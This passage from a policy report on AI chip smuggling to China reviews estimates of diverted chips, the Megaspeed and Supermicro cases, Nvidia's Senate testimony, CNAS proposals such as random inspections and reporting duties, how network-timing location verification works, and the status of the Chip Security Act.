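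American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and visited the company in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to it the same month. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports, and Singapore has its own inquiry. In November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which bars them from buying American technology without a licence. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule but did not state that any took place.

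Epoch AI's range of zero to 50,000 chips is a fair way to treat this evidence. Epoch AI also publishes a simpler total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which counts all 50,000 chips as diverted. Leaving out Megaspeed would reduce that total to about 170,000.

### Did pathway two deserve more weight?

Grunewald and Fist gave a 20 percent chance that pathway two, bulk buying by cloud companies, mattered in 2024. The Supermicro case suggests this was too low. Company-1 bought perhaps 40,000 chips a year on average, within the 10,000 to 100,000 that CNAS assumed for a front company, and prosecutors allege that it passed most of them on.

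Company-1 only partly matches the working cloud company that CNAS had imagined. According to the indictment, it had no room to store or use most of what it bought, and relied on replicas. Megaspeed seems a closer match, but nobody has shown that it smuggled anything. Even so, Company-1 was a single front, active in 2024, that bought on a larger scale than pathway one allows for. In hindsight, the chance that both routes mattered that year should be well above 20 percent.

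Giving pathway two more weight would raise the CNAS median, but the true total is not necessarily higher. Company-1 worked with brokers who had customers in China, so some of its chips may already be in the count of vendors' sales. The case may instead account for some of the roughly 40 unreported orders, of 2,400 chips each, that pathway one's median requires. Company-1 alone could have supplied up to 40,000 chips in 2024, equal to about 17 of those orders.

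C4ADS (2026) also found 50 small shipments of restricted GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of roughly $270,000 each, which is around the price of one server. This is consistent with CNAS's account of many small purchases, but the total is only about 0.5% of the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent.

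### Nvidia's change of position

In 2025, Nvidia maintained that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. After the Supermicro charges, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether remarks by Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had misled officials deciding on export licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

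Huang stopped denying the smuggling on December 3, 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement. He said Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he also said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating, after Megaspeed blocked some inspections.

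The testimony settles whether smuggling happens, at least between Nvidia and its critics, but not how much, because Huang gave no number. The most specific published criticism of the CNAS estimate is still Epoch AI's objection that applying one sales figure to every vendor makes the range too wide. Epoch AI's own median for 2024 is higher than the CNAS median.

### Grunewald's later view

In 2026, Grunewald called smuggling a serious problem but did not think it had made the export controls ineffective. The later estimates broadly support him. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is a large share of China's computing power but only about 3 percent of the world's, roughly what the American company xAI had. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including about a million that Chinese companies can rent abroad, compared with about 20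 million worldwide.

His view would be harder to defend if the true number is near the top of Epoch AI's range. At 1.6 million H100-equivalents, smuggled chips would provide more of the AI computing power inside China than legal imports and Chinese-made chips combined.

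## The recommendations and how location verification would work

Both CNAS papers recommend ways to make smuggling harder. Several of the proposals would also produce the data that researchers lacked when they estimated how many chips were smuggled.

### The 2023 proposal: a registry and random inspections

BIS has no reliable record of where exported chips are supposed to be, so it can't tell when some go missing. In 2023, CNAS proposed that the agency build a registry of exported AI chips and inspect a random sample of them. Owners would report every chip they resold, destroyed or lost. Every two weeks BIS would draw serial numbers at random and tell the owners to present those chips at short notice.

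To save money, owners could post the chips to one of 30 US Commercial Service offices around the world. The deadline would be too short for anyone to fetch a chip from China first. Staff would check the serial number, look for signs of tampering and return the chip within a day or two. The inspections would disrupt data centres very little. CNAS estimated that about 5 percent of A100s in heavy use fail each year, while inspectors would call in only 0.05 percent of chips.

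The number of inspections follows from basic probability. If smugglers have taken N of the S chips in the registry, a single random draw misses all of the smuggled chips with probability 1 − N/S. To have a probability p of drawing at least one of them, BIS needs this many inspections:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

CNAS put the world stock of exported controlled chips at 1 million and wanted 90 percent confidence of noticing if 10,000 had gone missing, roughly the number in a large training cluster:

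n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) ≈ 229

Maintaining the same confidence in every six-month period takes about 460 inspections a year. CNAS estimated the cost at about $11 million a year. Nearly all of this is for staff and equipment, since 500 inspections at $200 each cost $100,000.

The formula assumes that BIS is equally likely to draw any chip and that a smuggled chip always fails its inspection. In practice, BIS cannot draw a chip that never entered the registry, and some owners will cheat. If smugglers passed half of their inspections, BIS would need about 460 inspections every six months instead of 229.

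Random inspections would also measure the scale of smuggling, which no other evidence has done. Suppose the registry held 10 million chips and 140,000 of them were in China. A thousand honest inspections would find about 14 chips missing, and BIS could then estimate with 90 percent confidence that the total was between roughly 85,000 and 220,000. That range is far narrower than the CNAS model's interval for 2024.

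*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates short-notice return requests as highly effective but lists them among the methods that nobody yet uses to check compliance with export controls.

### The six recommendations of 2025

The 2025 paper replaces the registry with a lighter reporting duty, and random inspections are not among its six recommendations.

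| Recommendation | Gap it would close | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger checks on buyers | Sellers often know only their own customers | Nvidia, server makers and distributors |
| Reports of large transfers | BIS doesn't know who holds the chips | BIS, under its existing powers |
| Location verification | Inspections are rare and easy to fool | Nvidia and other chip designers, with BIS requiring its use |
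| Intelligence support | BIS can't map smuggling networks alone | The Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Secretary |
| Rewards and private lawsuits for whistleblowers | Insiders have little reason to come forward | Congress |
| A BIS budget of $313 million instead of $191 million | BIS has few officers and outdated tools | Congress |

Some chip companies already verify customers' addresses, forbid resale by contract and audit their distributors. Grunewald and Fist doubt this will reduce smuggling much, because most diversion probably happens after the distributors have sold the chips. They want Nvidia to demand similar checks from every company in its distribution network, and suggest it could refuse to sell to those that don't comply. But a company's own checks offer little protection against its senior staff, as the charges against Supermicro's co-founder show.

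The reporting duty would apply when more than 100 controlled items change owner or address within three months and a foreign company or place is involved. The previous owner would send BIS the serial numbers and the new holder's details by the end of the following month. Grunewald and Fist modelled their draft on an existing rule for thermal imaging cameras. The threshold may be too high to catch the small purchases of pathway one, since Grunewald and Aird assumed only about 100 chips a year for each shell company. Grunewald and Fist don't specify whether a distributor must add together its sales to different customers. If it doesn't have to, many of these purchases would go unreported.

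BIS already has an intelligence unit, but it mainly supports reviews of licence applications, which smugglers don't submit. Grunewald and Fist suggest a joint team of BIS staff and intelligence analysts that would map smuggling networks, warn of planned shipments and estimate how many chips get through. The team could base its estimate partly on evidence that outside researchers never see, although the government might keep the result secret.

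The whistleblower programme would pay informants, including non-Americans, 10 to 30 percent of any resulting penalty. It is modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, a US financial regulator, which has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Congress could also allow private individuals to sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. Rewards seem well suited to chip smuggling, since journalists learned most of what they know about it from people in the trade.

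### Smugglers' profits and the BIS budget

To show how badly BIS is outmatched, Grunewald and Fist compare its budget with what smugglers might earn. They assume that smugglers sell 100,000 chips a year at 1.3 times the manufacturer's price. Their total implies a price of about $30,000 per chip:

100,000 × $30,000 × 0.3 = $900 million

This gross profit is about 16 times the $55 million that BIS had for export enforcement in 2024. It does not subtract what smugglers pay for brokers, shell companies and shipping, and it depends on the uncertain number of chips. But even at 17,000 chips, near the bottom of the CNAS range, the profit would be about $150 million. That is nearly three times the enforcement budget, which BIS has to spread over every kind of controlled good.

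Grunewald and Fist also argue that the larger budget would pay for itself if it led to civil penalties on just 2,100 more H100s a year. They recommend an increase of $122 million, so BIS would have to collect about $58,000 per chip, nearly twice its price. BIS can collect such sums from a large company, as it did in 2023 when it imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate for selling hard drives to Huawei, but a shell company in Malaysia may have no money to collect.

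The White House has since requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald expect the agency to remain short of resources even if Congress approves the request, so they favour methods that private companies can carry out and that need few additional officials.

### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification is the recommendation that comes closest to this. The technical basis is IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank where Grunewald works. It rejects GPS because satellite signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre and are easy to fake. Instead, it proposes timing how long the chip takes to answer a message:

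1. The designer gives each chip its own secret key. The H100 already has security hardware that could probably store one, so a firmware update may be enough.
2. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known place outside China, sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.
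4. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 km per millisecond. The measured time covers both directions, so the calculation uses half of it:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

Suppose a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. The signal took at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 400 km of Singapore. Southern China is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip can't be in China. It could still be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, so the method would miss a diversion from Singapore to Malaysia.

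A chip's owner can delay its reply, but that only enlarges the area where the chip could be. The owner can't make the signal travel faster than the cable allows. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a round trip by fibre would take at least 38 milliseconds. Radio and laser links can be faster than fibre, but no signal can exceed the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. Even at that speed, a 4-millisecond round trip limits the distance to 600 km.

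IAPS illustrates the method with real network measurements. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka, which gives a maximum distance of 933 km and makes a location in China implausible. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives 4,848 km and leaves China well within range. The Tokyo result has little margin, because at the speed of light in a vacuum the signal could have come from 1,400 km away, far enough to include part of north-eastern China. A landmark server in Tokyo would solve this problem.

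### Borders, slow networks and missing replies

The closer a data centre is to China, the faster the reply must be to rule out China as the location. At a site 100 km from the border, the reply must arrive within 1 millisecond, even if the landmark server is next door. Verification is therefore difficult in Taiwan and South Korea, which need more landmark servers than Europe or South America.

Internet traffic also takes indirect routes. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times farther away. A delay that long can't rule out any place on Earth, so an honest owner with a poor connection may fail the test. IAPS thinks this could happen in more than half of cases if the server calculated distances using the speed of light in a vacuum.

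Careful measurement can reduce failures. An unsigned technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests sending about 20 messages in a row, using the fastest reply, and flagging a chip only if suspicious results continue for hours or days.

A missing reply is harder to interpret. The chip may be in China, but it may also be in a warehouse, switched off, broken or behind a firewall. A smuggler can also disconnect it, so the system depends on making owners account for chips that do not respond. One missing reply is weak evidence of smuggling, but if a new company buys 2,400 chips and none of them responds, BIS has a good reason to send an inspector.

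Grunewald and Fist recommend that buyers verify each chip's location within a month of shipment and regularly after that. In the Malaysian case, the servers could have passed a first check before they left for China, but they would have failed the next one. The replicas in the Supermicro case could not have passed any check, because a dummy server has no chip to sign the reply.

The same records could help test the estimate for 2024. If Nvidia extended the update to chips it sold that year, the number that buyers could not account for would be a rough upper limit on the number smuggled. Broken and retired chips would inflate the figure, and Nvidia would need resellers' help to trace the buyers.

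IAPS does not consider the method secure against every adversary, because a well-funded state might be able to interfere with the network or the landmark servers. According to the paper, the system should deter most smugglers and raise costs for the rest, which is enough to make it useful for enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using it for routine monitoring, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

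### Objections to location verification

One objection is that a mandatory feature of this kind could be a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to spy on a chip or disable it. Foreign customers might then prefer chips from another country. Grunewald and Fist reply that the method reveals only the chip's rough location and that the owner chooses when to prove it.

The first part of this reply is convincing, because a server can time a signed message without any access to the owner's data. The second part is weaker, because owners have a real choice only while the system remains voluntary. Grunewald and Fist themselves propose that BIS require regular proof as a condition for importing chips, so an owner who refused would lose access to future supplies.

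Customers may also worry that location verification will lead to automatic restrictions on their chips. IAPS discusses chips that would slow down or stop working if they could not verify their location, and *5G CATS* (2026) proposes separate hardware that would act against chips outside their permitted area. Such features would deter smugglers far more than a report to BIS, since a stolen chip would lose its value. But a false alarm would interrupt an honest customer's work. Slow connections could cause verification to fail often enough that automatic shutdown would be premature.

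Cost is a minor objection. IAPS first estimated that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. That is still small compared with the $120 million that one Chinese company paid for its smuggled servers. A demonstration on H100s used servers from Google's cloud, so the system may not need new ones.

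The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, raised a more basic objection in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the requirements, said Nvidia representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. The demonstration on H100s is better evidence that the method can work, but nobody has yet shown how often it would wrongly flag honest owners across millions of chips.

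### What Nvidia and Congress had done by December 2026

Nvidia offers software that can report whether a customer's chips are inside an authorised region, but customers have to opt in, according to *5G CATS*. The software may help an honest cloud company find stolen equipment, but a front company would leave it switched off.

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. As introduced in May 2025, it required location verification within six months, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Checking location by network timing is one of about four options, which also include periodic on-site audits and, according to Newsroom America, statements by the companies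 themselves.

Whether the law works will depend largely on the mechanism chosen. Rehman points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a company could prepare for them, as the Malaysian broker did. A company's own statement is less reliable than an audit, since a front company has already lied about who will use the chips.

In July 2026, members of Congress moved to add the act and two other measures against China to the annual defence bill. The Chinese government denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott's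 approval was the last one needed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The measures were therefore likely to become law, but had not yet done so in early December.

Another measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The policy researcher Sam Winter-Levy raised the concern in Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips. A ban written into law would make those restrictions harder for a president to reverse, but it would also preserve the incentive to smuggle Blackwell chips.

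A bipartisan group introduced a separate bill for the whistleblower programme in the Senate in April 2025. That bill is not one of the three measures intended for the defence bill. If the Chip Security Act passes with the one-year deadline, exporters may not have to meet its requirements until the end of 2027.
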